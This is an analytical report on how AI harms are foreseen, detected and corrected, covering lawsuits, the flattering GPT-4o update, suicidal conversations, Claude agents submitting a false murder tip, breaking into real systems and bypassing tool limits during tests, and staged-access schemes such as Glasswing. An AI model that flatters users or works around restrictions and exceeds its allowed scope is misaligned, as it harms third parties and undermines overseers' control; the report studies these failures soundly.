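The US Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so opponents of AI companies have turned to the courts. On 12 November 2026, the consumer organisation Public Citizen and three other non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The groups want a judge to stop these companies from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

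The suit relies on California's unfair competition law, under which a court can forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, including developing AI that improves itself and deploying systems that hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs also allege a public nuisance, an old legal ground for stopping conduct that endangers the public's health or property. A private organisation can sue under the unfair competition law only if it has lost money or property. The plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted this argument in a 2023 case about a health insurer.

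Courts have also yet to decide related requests. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), Florida sued OpenAI in June and asked the judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The eight states that sued in October want a ban on self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure the models are aligned with human values. In mid-November, Florida's motion was still pending and no court had ruled on the non-profits' suit. OpenAI voluntarily paused training of its most capable models in September, but the pause has since ended.

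The plaintiffs' strongest point is that a catastrophe is foreseeable, because they can prove it from the companies' own words. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites a stock market filing in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

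However, a general warning is less useful as grounds for an order, because it does not specify which model is dangerous or what safeguard would be enough. A judge will want to know both before halting an entire line of research. The break-ins are more specific evidence, but they better support a narrower order, such as a ban on tests with live internet access until the developer shows that its containment works.

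### Were these harms unforeseeable?

| Harm | First public evidence | First binding responses | Time taken | What people knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of personal data by ChatGPT | Leak on 20 March 2023 | Italian order, 30 March 2023 | 10 days | EU law already required a legal basis |
| Sexualised images made with Grok | Late December 2025 | Indonesian block, 10 January 2026; EU ban, 2 December 2026 | About two weeks; about eleven months | DeepNude had done the same in 2019 |
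| AI agents breaking into other organisations | July 2026 | None from the Commission by 6 December 2026 | Over four months so far | The AI Act's preamble mentioned the danger |
| Catastrophe caused by advanced AI | None has occurred | No injunction by mid-November 2026 | Not applicable | Company leaders had warned of it |

People had foreseen all of these kinds of harm. This does not show that unforeseeable harms are rare, because regulators act most readily on harms they recognise. Less noticeable faults, such as safeguards that weaken in long conversations, are more likely to come as a surprise.

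This gives only limited support to prior prevention. Prevention that depends on legislators acting on forecasts has a serious problem if they usually wait for a scandal, and its defenders can excuse almost any failure by saying that someone should have acted. Legislators also had a reasonable excuse for not acting, because by 2021 experts had predicted far more AI harms than any parliament could legislate against, and many of those harms have not become serious. Experience of use helped to identify the ones that did. Supporters of learning by deployment can fairly claim this as a benefit, although the information came through harm to the women in the Grok pictures.

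### How a documented harm changes the duty

Courts rarely require anyone to foresee a harm in detail. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy in Edinburgh suffered severe burns when a paraffin lamp exploded at a manhole that workmen had left unattended. The House of Lords held the defendant liable because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving such lamps within reach of children, even if an explosion was not. By the same reasoning, the maker of an image tool could not escape liability just because it had not predicted the exact wording of users' requests.

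Before a harm first occurs, lawyers can argue about whether the risk was reasonably foreseeable under Article 9 of the AI Act. Once the harm is documented, the risk is known, which weakens the defence that nobody could have foreseen it, both for the provider that caused the harm and for every provider of a similar system. The general duty to look for risks also becomes more precise, because it now includes a specific test that providers have no good reason to skip. If one employment service publishes a report that its chatbot gave jobseekers the wrong deadlines, every other service planning a similar chatbot ought to check for that mistake.

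The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software, applies a similar idea to compensation. A manufacturer can generally escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. But the relevant period includes any time after the sale when the product remains under the manufacturer's control, as a chatbot does when its developer hosts and updates it. The developer may therefore be liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered at release but that became discoverable while it still controlled the product.

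What preventive law can do after release depends on who knows about the harm. If a company finds a fault in its own records, its duty may begin well before the public hears of it. Its competitors learn of the fault only if the company publishes it or the law requires it to report the incident. Even a developer that knows about a harm may have no safeguard that works well enough, and it then has to consider whether to offer that function at all.

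### Always one harm late?

Critics say that this kind of preventive law prevents only the kinds of harm that have already appeared. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) make this complaint about sexual deepfakes in *Targeted and Ignored*. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including 46 women, to such material. This count is broad, since only eight had manipulated images of themselves online at the time, while others appeared on pages advertising nudification tools or in leftover search results. They argue that EU rules act only after the harm is done and rely on victims to find and report the images, a criticism that does not depend on the total.

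One reply is that a ban made after the first case still protects everyone who would have been harmed later. This is a good argument when the harm falls on many people one after another, as it does with nudification. The leading sites attract millions of visits from the EU every month, so even a late ban could spare many women if authorities enforce it. But more women are likely to be harmed with each month of delay.

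The ban's wording also lets it cover tools that nobody has built yet. Legislators prohibited a result, sexual material of an identifiable person without consent, rather than one feature of Grok, which the next company could have offered in another form. The harm became apparent through deployment, but a developer planning an image model for 2028 must deal with it before release. The ban won't help against new kinds of abuse, such as fake recordings that humiliate someone without being sexual.

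A ban also does little about copies already in circulation. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover misuse of models with published weights, and to place duties on app stores, payment providers and hosting companies. Those companies can cut off a commercial site, but they can do little about someone who runs a model at home. The reply fails completely for a harm as grave as an engineered epidemic, because the first such epidemic may kill millions.

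## How quickly have developers found and corrected harms in use?

Public authorities took between ten days and eleven months to act on the ChatGPT leak and the Grok images. Learning from deployment should be faster, because a developer that hosts its own model can change it overnight. Whether it is faster depends on whether the delay is measured from when a fault begins to affect people or from when the developer recognises it. A company may act within hours of recognising a fault that has already affected people for months.

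### The flattering GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began a two-day release of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company corrected the problem. Staff monitored early use for two days and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first fix came about three days after the release began, and the full one after about five.

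Outsiders noticed the fault too. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. A single exchange was enough to reveal the fault in a Bloomberg example repeated in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, where someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and received them.

OpenAI had tested the update before release, and most of the results were good. Automated tests of the model's behaviour showed nothing alarming. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a company gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers did say that the model "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious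 users. The company released the update because of the good figures, despite the testers' unease, and later said this was "the wrong call".

Several changes probably caused the problem together, though each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes reward an agreeable answer over an accurate one. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery. The A/B test also measured user approval, so it was badly suited to detecting excessive flattery.

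OpenAI may have been able to find the sycophancy in GPT‑4o without a public release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave, already had a whole section against sycophancy. OpenAI knew about this kind of fault but had not built a test for it. It learned from the release that its testers' doubts deserved more weight. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

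Afterwards the company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat personality and behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics looked good. It also planned an optional trial phase for some updates and promised to announce small changes as well as large ones. These measures could not undo decisions people had already made on the model's advice.

The rollback was quick, but it was also a narrow correction. It removed only what the April update had added and returned users to an earlier version of GPT-4o. OpenAI's staff had already been discussing that version's tendency to flatter users for some time. Adam Raine died two weeks before the update, so withdrawing it could not have fixed whatever went wrong in his conversations.

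### Suicidal conversations and emotional reliance

Nobody can say exactly when this harm began. ChatGPT had been public since November 2022 and had included GPT-4o since May 2024, but Raine's parents found his conversations only after his death.

OpenAI had identified the danger before the Raines sued. In its May 2025 account of the flattering update, it listed mental health and emotional over-reliance among its concerns and admitted that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus. It was researching emotional reliance at the time but had not yet made that research part of its release checks. When it released GPT-5 in August, it was still working on better benchmarks for distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). An update on 3 October improved the default model's responses to distress. On 27 October, almost six months after it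 had written about the gap, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models.

That announcement, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), also estimated what percentages of users were affected. The Australian Psychological Society converted two of the three percentages into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users. The same calculation gives the third number.

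| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Fall in substandard replies in real use | Score on difficult test cases, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 65% | 27% to 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 65% | 77% to 91% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | About 80% | 50% to 97% |

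These are counts of people who showed signs of distress or attachment, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them, and some people appear in more than one row. Many would have been in distress without ChatGPT, and some may have found its answers helpful. The estimates are also sensitive to detection errors because the conversations are so rare. Wrongly flagging one user in 2,000 would add 400,000 people to a count based on 800 million users, while missing conversations would lower it. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

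A 65% fall does not show how many poor replies remain. If one in twenty of the 1.2 million people with suicidal thoughts used to receive a poor reply each week, about 21,000 still would after the fall. OpenAI selected the test cases because models tend to fail them, so GPT-5's score of 27% does not mean that it mishandled most conversations about psychosis. The score does suggest that OpenAI had not applied the lesson of April very well to GPT-5, which it released in August.

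OpenAI also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare more than 1,800 replies, and they found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The raters agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, though disagreement alone is unlikely to explain differences this large. All of these measures concern the quality of replies, so they cannot show whether fewer people harmed themselves.

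Later results were mixed. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. In May 2026 it reported a 50% improvement in such conversations from further training. The later tests were presumably harder, but a reader who saw only the first figure would have thought the problem nearly solved. Replies that encouraged emotional reliance became much more common with GPT-5.4, even though OpenAI had already announced that it would test every new model for this fault. OpenAI's simulation had also failed to predict the rise.

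The Raines' suit, an early one of many, came only weeks before the October 2025 update. Clinicians had been helping OpenAI for several months by then, so the suit may have hastened work that was already under way. Neither an update nor damages won in court can undo the deaths.

### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's record covers its own tests and internal use, so it shows how well a company can monitor a model when it controls the conditions and keeps the transcripts. In a test on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model on sale since October 2025, invented example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send the Philadelphia police information about unsolved killings. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in the site's form as though it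 might have information about a murder.

The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, which CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates to 7 October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. Luck, or the site's own handling of spam, kept detectives from wasting time on it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report the tip. In total, Anthropic took 81 days to find the tip and report it.

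Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) followed two days later and grouped such behaviour into four categories. Claude had submitted a sensitive form, run commands on someone else's server, reached restricted data and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House. Most of the cases were what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around the obstacle when it should stop.

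*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the company found most of these cases in a review of old transcripts that began in July. Anthropic has since changed its training and switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring tools work reliably. It reports that the tools blocked every case it had described. That is a reasonable first check, though tools built after these incidents ought to catch them.

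A more serious case took longer to find. In July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins that it had found by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a batch of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff came across the batch in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth break-in that had happened in January, about seven months earlier.

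### What made correction fast or slow

| Case | Release | When the harm began | Who noticed | What the developer did | What could not be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o | 24–25 April 2025 | On release | Users and OpenAI, within days; some testers had doubts earlier | New instructions on 27 April; old version restored by 29 April | Decisions already made on its advice |
| Suicidal conversations and emotional reliance | ChatGPT in November 2022, GPT-4o in May 2024 | Unknown | In Raine's case, his parents, after his death | Updated model on 3 October 2025; further training by May 2026 | Deaths |
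| False police tip | Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic, reviewing transcripts | Told police on 7 October 2026; cut internet access in tests | Little, since investigators never saw the tip |
| Fourth break-in during tests | Early version of Opus 4.6, in testing | January 2026 | Anthropic, in August 2026 | Notified those affected; searched far more transcripts | The intrusion itself |

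GPT-4o's flattery was easy to detect because anybody could provoke it in one exchange and post a screenshot. But when a safeguard weakens over months, only someone who reads months of messages can see it. The person best placed to report the weakening may not be well enough to notice it, and a person who has become attached to a chatbot may not see the attachment as a problem.

Holding the data helped developers find harms less than one might expect. OpenAI's own product had produced Raine's conversations, and Anthropic had the transcript of the false tip, but a record is useful only if somebody looks for the right thing in it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic began its July review of past tests after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Disclosure by one developer can therefore speed up detection at another,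 though the first developer has little commercial reason to provide that benefit.

Harms are also easier to find and correct when recipients can recognise AI output. ChatGPT's users knew they were talking to ChatGPT. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records for 81 days, but they could not tell from the anonymous form that an AI system had written it. A label identifying the sender as an automated agent might have let them complain the same week.

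Usage figures can delay correction because some faults improve them. Users in OpenAI's A/B test preferred the flattering model, and a lonely person who comes to depend on a chatbot will probably use it more. A similar problem may affect agents, since a measure of completed tasks will reward a model for getting past a restriction. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update even though early users had liked it, so a company can overrule such figures. But it did so under heavy public criticism, and emotional reliance attracts much less criticism until something terrible happens.

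### What outsiders could check

The April update is the case with the best evidence independent of OpenAI. Users published their conversations, and Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had published what he said were the model's hidden instructions before and after the change. But the explanation of what went wrong in training comes from OpenAI. Willison (2025), who blogs about software and AI, called the company's first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good engineering report after a system failure.

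Outsiders have much less evidence about suicide and emotional reliance. They would need OpenAI's records to check the weekly estimates or the 65% to 80% improvements. The clinicians brought outside expertise, but they worked with OpenAI on the definitions and ideal replies as well as on the ratings. The lawsuits supply evidence that OpenAI did not choose, including whole conversations. However, they concern the gravest cases, so they cannot show how often such harm occurs, and the complaints contain only one side's allegations.

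The police confirmed from their own records that they received the false tip and that it went no further. Readers have to rely on Anthropic for most of the rest of the October report. Rijo points out that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed, so nobody can calculate how often Claude behaved this way.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is a useful comparison because it ran its own tests and held its own records. On 4 August 2026 it published an incident report about the cyber abilities of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5. According to the summary in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model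 internet access and has since stopped doing so by default. Unlike Anthropic's October report, the institute's report gave both the number of incidents and the number of runs, and it came out eleven weeks before Anthropic's assessment of the same tests. The institute's error also shows that an outside tester can let a model do harm, as a developer can.

### Two readings of the record

Defenders of learning from deployment can point out that these companies acted quickly once they understood a fault. OpenAI took about a day to replace a model used by hundreds of millions of people, faster than any recall of cars or medicines could be. It then changed its release process, and by its own measures the later update cut poor replies about suicide by roughly two thirds. Anthropic disclosed embarrassing incidents that outsiders might never have connected to it. OpenAI's July 2026 account of pausing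 a model after limited internal use suggests that a company can sometimes find faults before the public encounters them.

Critics can accept all of that and still object that users suffered the harms from which developers learned. OpenAI had a written rule against flattery, and some testers sensed that something was wrong, but it released the update anyway. Raine's parents discovered what had happened to their son only after his death. In Philadelphia, Anthropic's test could have harmed a murder victim's relatives, who had no part in the test and could not have agreed to it.

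The evidence so far supports the defenders' view that harms can be repaired quickly, but also the critics' view that they can take too long to detect. Repair was quick whenever a company knew what to change and controlled the model. Detection took days for a fault that annoyed people in public, and months for faults that were private, gradual or hidden in a company's files. The faults that took months to detect did the worst damage, so the five-day withdrawal of GPT-4o is a poor guide to how long a serious harm will last.

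The record also favours the defenders because it can include only faults that somebody eventually found. Anthropic tried to measure this gap after the fourth break-in. It widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access and had Claude review those. The search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as severe. That is reassuring about Anthropic's tests, although the company used its own model to examine its own model's conduct. This kind of search would also miss other harms, such as a user slowly becoming dependent on a chatbot.

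## What has staged access shown in practice?

Staged access, in which a developer releases a model to a small group before everyone else, is the main way companies and governments have tried to combine prevention with learning from use. Its results depend partly on who the first users are, whether staff, security specialists, paying customers or a random sample of the public. They also depend on what is measured, because a fault that nobody measures can pass through any number of stages. There should be a test for opening the next stage, preferably fixed before the results come in, and the developer, a government or an independent body may apply it. It also matters whether a stage can be reversed.

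The employment service could make these choices for its chatbot quite easily. If its managers wanted to be 95% confident that fewer than one answer in 1,000 gives a wrong deadline, they would need about 3,000 answers without a mistake. They could collect these by having 300 volunteers ask ten questions each. If a mistake appeared, the managers would fix it and start again, and jobseekers would still have the old web page.

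### GPT-2

OpenAI released the four versions of GPT-2 in order of size. It published the smallest in February 2019 but held back the largest because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. The middle two followed in May and August. OpenAI published the largest in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Two computer science graduates had already trained and published their own copy in August.

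OpenAI could not have reversed any of these stages, because it published the weights each time. The evidence for moving to the next stage was also weak. Someone who used GPT-2 to write spam had no reason to tell OpenAI, and a larger version could be harmful even if a smaller one was not. The delay gave researchers nine months to study the model, but the graduates' copy showed how quickly other people can release a version of a model that its developer is holding back.

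### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic staged access to Claude Mythos Preview by limiting who could use it. On 7 April 2026, the company announced that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how eleven other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use it to search their own software for flaws. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. The aim was to let defenders repair flaws before attackers had an equally capable model.

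Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Before it released any model of that class to the public, it wanted filters that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it intended to try them first on a less dangerous model. That order makes sense, because a filter failure does less damage when the model is weaker. But Anthropic did not say in its announcement how well the filters had to work before the next stage could begin. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Willison (2026) wrote on the day of the launch that the restriction sounded necessary.

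Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported on 22 May that the partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company extended access to about 150 more organisations in June.

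### Finding flaws and fixing them

The first stage also showed that people could not repair flaws nearly as fast as Mythos found them, a problem that had little to do with the model's behaviour. Anthropic was using its models to search open-source software, which anyone may inspect and volunteers often maintain, and it published running totals. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, preserved some of the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures on its public dashboard.

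| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws with a released fix | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a fix | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, the total of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day and the total of fixes by about three.

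By a harsher count that became better known, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew of. The security firm VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's list of individual flaws (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, adds that Anthropic had reported 4,866 more to maintainers.

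The counts of 217 and 629 fixed flaws are both correct. The German site KIberblick explains in *Glasswing* (2026) that the ledger lists 217 flaws as "fixed", while maintainers have released fixes for 629, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger number is the better measure of repair. Even so, about seven in eight reported flaws still have no released fix, and some users will not have installed the fixes that exist.

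VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, was less careful in interpreting the number of ledger entries marked as duplicates, which rose from two in September to 1,670 in November. The firm took the rise as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the rise shows that Anthropic had counted many flaws twice, not that anyone else had found them.

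The ledger also omits most of what the partners did. KIberblick points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own software without telling anyone, so outsiders can measure only the open-source work. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it was strange so few flaws had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details.

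Much of the delay came from a shortage of people. By October, Poireault reports, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, and it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything. The accuracy of the reports varied greatly. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, analysed 34 reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) describes receiving 372 reports about radare2, a program for analysing software, and spotting no false positives. But radare2 is one person's hobby project, and its policy is to fix and disclose every known flaw within 24 hours. Mozilla, by contrast, had more than 100 developers working for about two months on its 271 flaws.

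AI might eventually do more of the repairs. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two models to fix six serious flaws under varying conditions. The models seldom fixed a flaw completely without changing the program's normal behaviour. They often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use. Newer models may do better, but maintainers will need evidence of that before they let a model patch critical software unsupervised.

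It is hard to tell whether Glasswing has made anyone safer. VulnCheck counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two, which it treats as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But the number would also be low if defenders' head start had worked, or if attackers had no comparable model. Glasswing did show the industry, while access to Mythos was still limited, that its capacity to fix flaws was too small.

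### Washington takes part

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which added a stage of government access before the first private partners receive a model. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. Under the order, participation is voluntary, and nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence or permit. The public may have to wait much longer than 30 days because the partner stage comes first, though some news reports described the 30 days as a wait before public release.

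The administration intervened before this framework was ready. Later that month, Anthropic took its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within days of unveiling them because a federal directive barred foreign nationals from using them. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that on 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version, stayed offline. The same day, OpenAI said it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers approved by the administration. OpenAI did not want this to become "the long-term default" and expected wider access within weeks.

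The events of June showed that a company can withdraw a hosted model from all its users almost at once, but showed much less about what evidence should lead a government to demand a withdrawal. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, said that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the action against Fable. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were deciding company by company, without a law or a process. Even if the officials had good reasons, developers could not learn from those reasons what to fix.

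The government's role then grew while its rules remained secret. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the administration was dictating who could use both companies' restricted models. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary. In early August, an official confirmed that the framework was complete but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In September, the US government asked to test new models ahead of Britain's AI Security Institute, which would leave the institute less time to warn developers before release.

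By mid-October the government still had not published the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models it covers, who has seen it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Conner calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system, which is fair if companies cannot refuse in practice. After June, a company would have reason to worry about refusing.

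### Filters and a pause

In September Anthropic began to give the public and its vetted users the same model with different filters. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide, dates the release of the public version, Fable 5.1, to 1 September. Fable declines high-risk requests about hacking and the life sciences or passes them to another model, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes those limits for vetted organisations. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. Ordinary users lose much less this way than they would if Anthropic withheld the whole model, but preventing public misuse then depends on the filters.

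On 30 November Anthropic decided that its misuse filters were not good enough for its next models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models until the filters improve, so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay that also announced a delay in training the next model.

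The decision is consistent with releasing Fable 5.1, because a more capable model can do more damage each time a filter fails. But unless Anthropic publishes the standard that the filters must meet, outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the company ends the pause for safety or commercial reasons. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the law to require embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and says that Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could at least see the test results behind a decision to resume release.

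### OpenAI's reviews before release

OpenAI has tied some of its safeguards to a model's measured abilities. In *Path to Astra*, it announced on 1 September that its Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which triggers stronger safeguards for release. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This rule gives the company less room to decide, after seeing the results, that its existing safeguards are enough.

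OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later that month, argued that developers should have to document safety before they continue certain kinds of advanced training. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, use by staff and release to customers, with a review before the model moves to each new stage. During research, the model stays in a contained environment. When staff begin to use it, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and monitors it closely. At release, the company adds protections against large-scale misuse. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

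These reviews fill a gap, because staged access used to begin only when a model left the company. The break-ins disclosed in July happened during testing, so a stage that began at release would have come too late. Use by staff can also reveal faults, as it did at OpenAI that month. However, OpenAI runs the tests, conducts the reviews and earns money from a release, so the arrangement depends on its willingness to delay its products.

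| Release | First users | What people examined | Condition for the next stage | Who decided | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Anyone, but only with the smallest version | Signs of misuse | No strong evidence of misuse | OpenAI | No |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 50 organisations | Flaws in software | Better filters | Anthropic | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | About 20 approved customers | Cybersecurity risk | None made public | OpenAI and the administration | Yes |
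| OpenAI's models since November 2026 | Researchers, then staff | Containment, behaviour and misuse | A review before each move | OpenAI | Yes, until weights are published |

### Are the first users like everyone else?

Glasswing's partners were security teams looking for software flaws, so they were unlikely to notice much else. Nearly all the results in Anthropic's May update concern software. Using Mythos to search a browser's code is unlikely to show whether people become emotionally dependent on it, or how well it advises them on when to claim a benefit.

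The problem is worse when a stage has few users. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a stage with 10,000 ordinary users chosen at random would include about seven such people in a week. If one in twenty of them received a poor reply, there would be only about a 30% chance of even one poor reply that week. With a million users, the developer could expect about 35 poor replies, though it would still have to find them.

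Some of these harms also take longer to appear than a stage lasts. Dependence can take months to develop, so a government that has a model for 30 days will not see it, however good its testers are. The executive order also does not call for testing for dependence, since its benchmarks concern hacking.

Choosing more typical users would not be enough, however. Ordinary users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the flattering GPT-4o update, and the few testers who had doubts about it were experts.

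The weakness comes partly from how developers have designed their stages. Security specialists are the right first users for a model that might help hackers, because they know what to look for and can fix what they find. A companion chatbot needs a different first stage. Researchers could perhaps recruit several thousand adult volunteers and ask them over some months about their sleep, friendships and reliance on the chatbot. That would be slow, and people in a crisis might be unwilling or unable to join. But it could reveal a gradual harm that security specialists would miss, before millions of people were exposed to it.

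### Who gets access first?

The choice of partners is also a question of fairness, because companies with early access can protect their own products and learn to use a new model while their competitors wait. Many of Glasswing's launch partners were already among the world's largest technology companies. Anthropic gave the participants up to $100 million in free use.

Anthropic's best answer is that these organisations maintain software on which billions of people depend. Everyone who uses Firefox benefits when Mozilla repairs it, whether or not they have access to Mythos. This is a good defence of the first list of partners, but it is weaker for a small hospital with old, specialised software that no partner maintains. The executive order acknowledges this problem by directing officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI security tools, including covered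 models where appropriate. Those hospitals, banks and utilities will also need people to install the fixes.

The work also burdens volunteers. Someone like Stenberg has to spend hours on reports that turn out to be wrong, while Anthropic gains evidence about its model and a reputation for public service. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations and lets maintainers choose whether to receive unchecked reports. The choice matters more than the donation because several maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

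Large developers may also gain from the government's framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House previewed the framework to selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked for it to be published, arguing that the largest laboratories could plan around the rules while everyone else did not know them.

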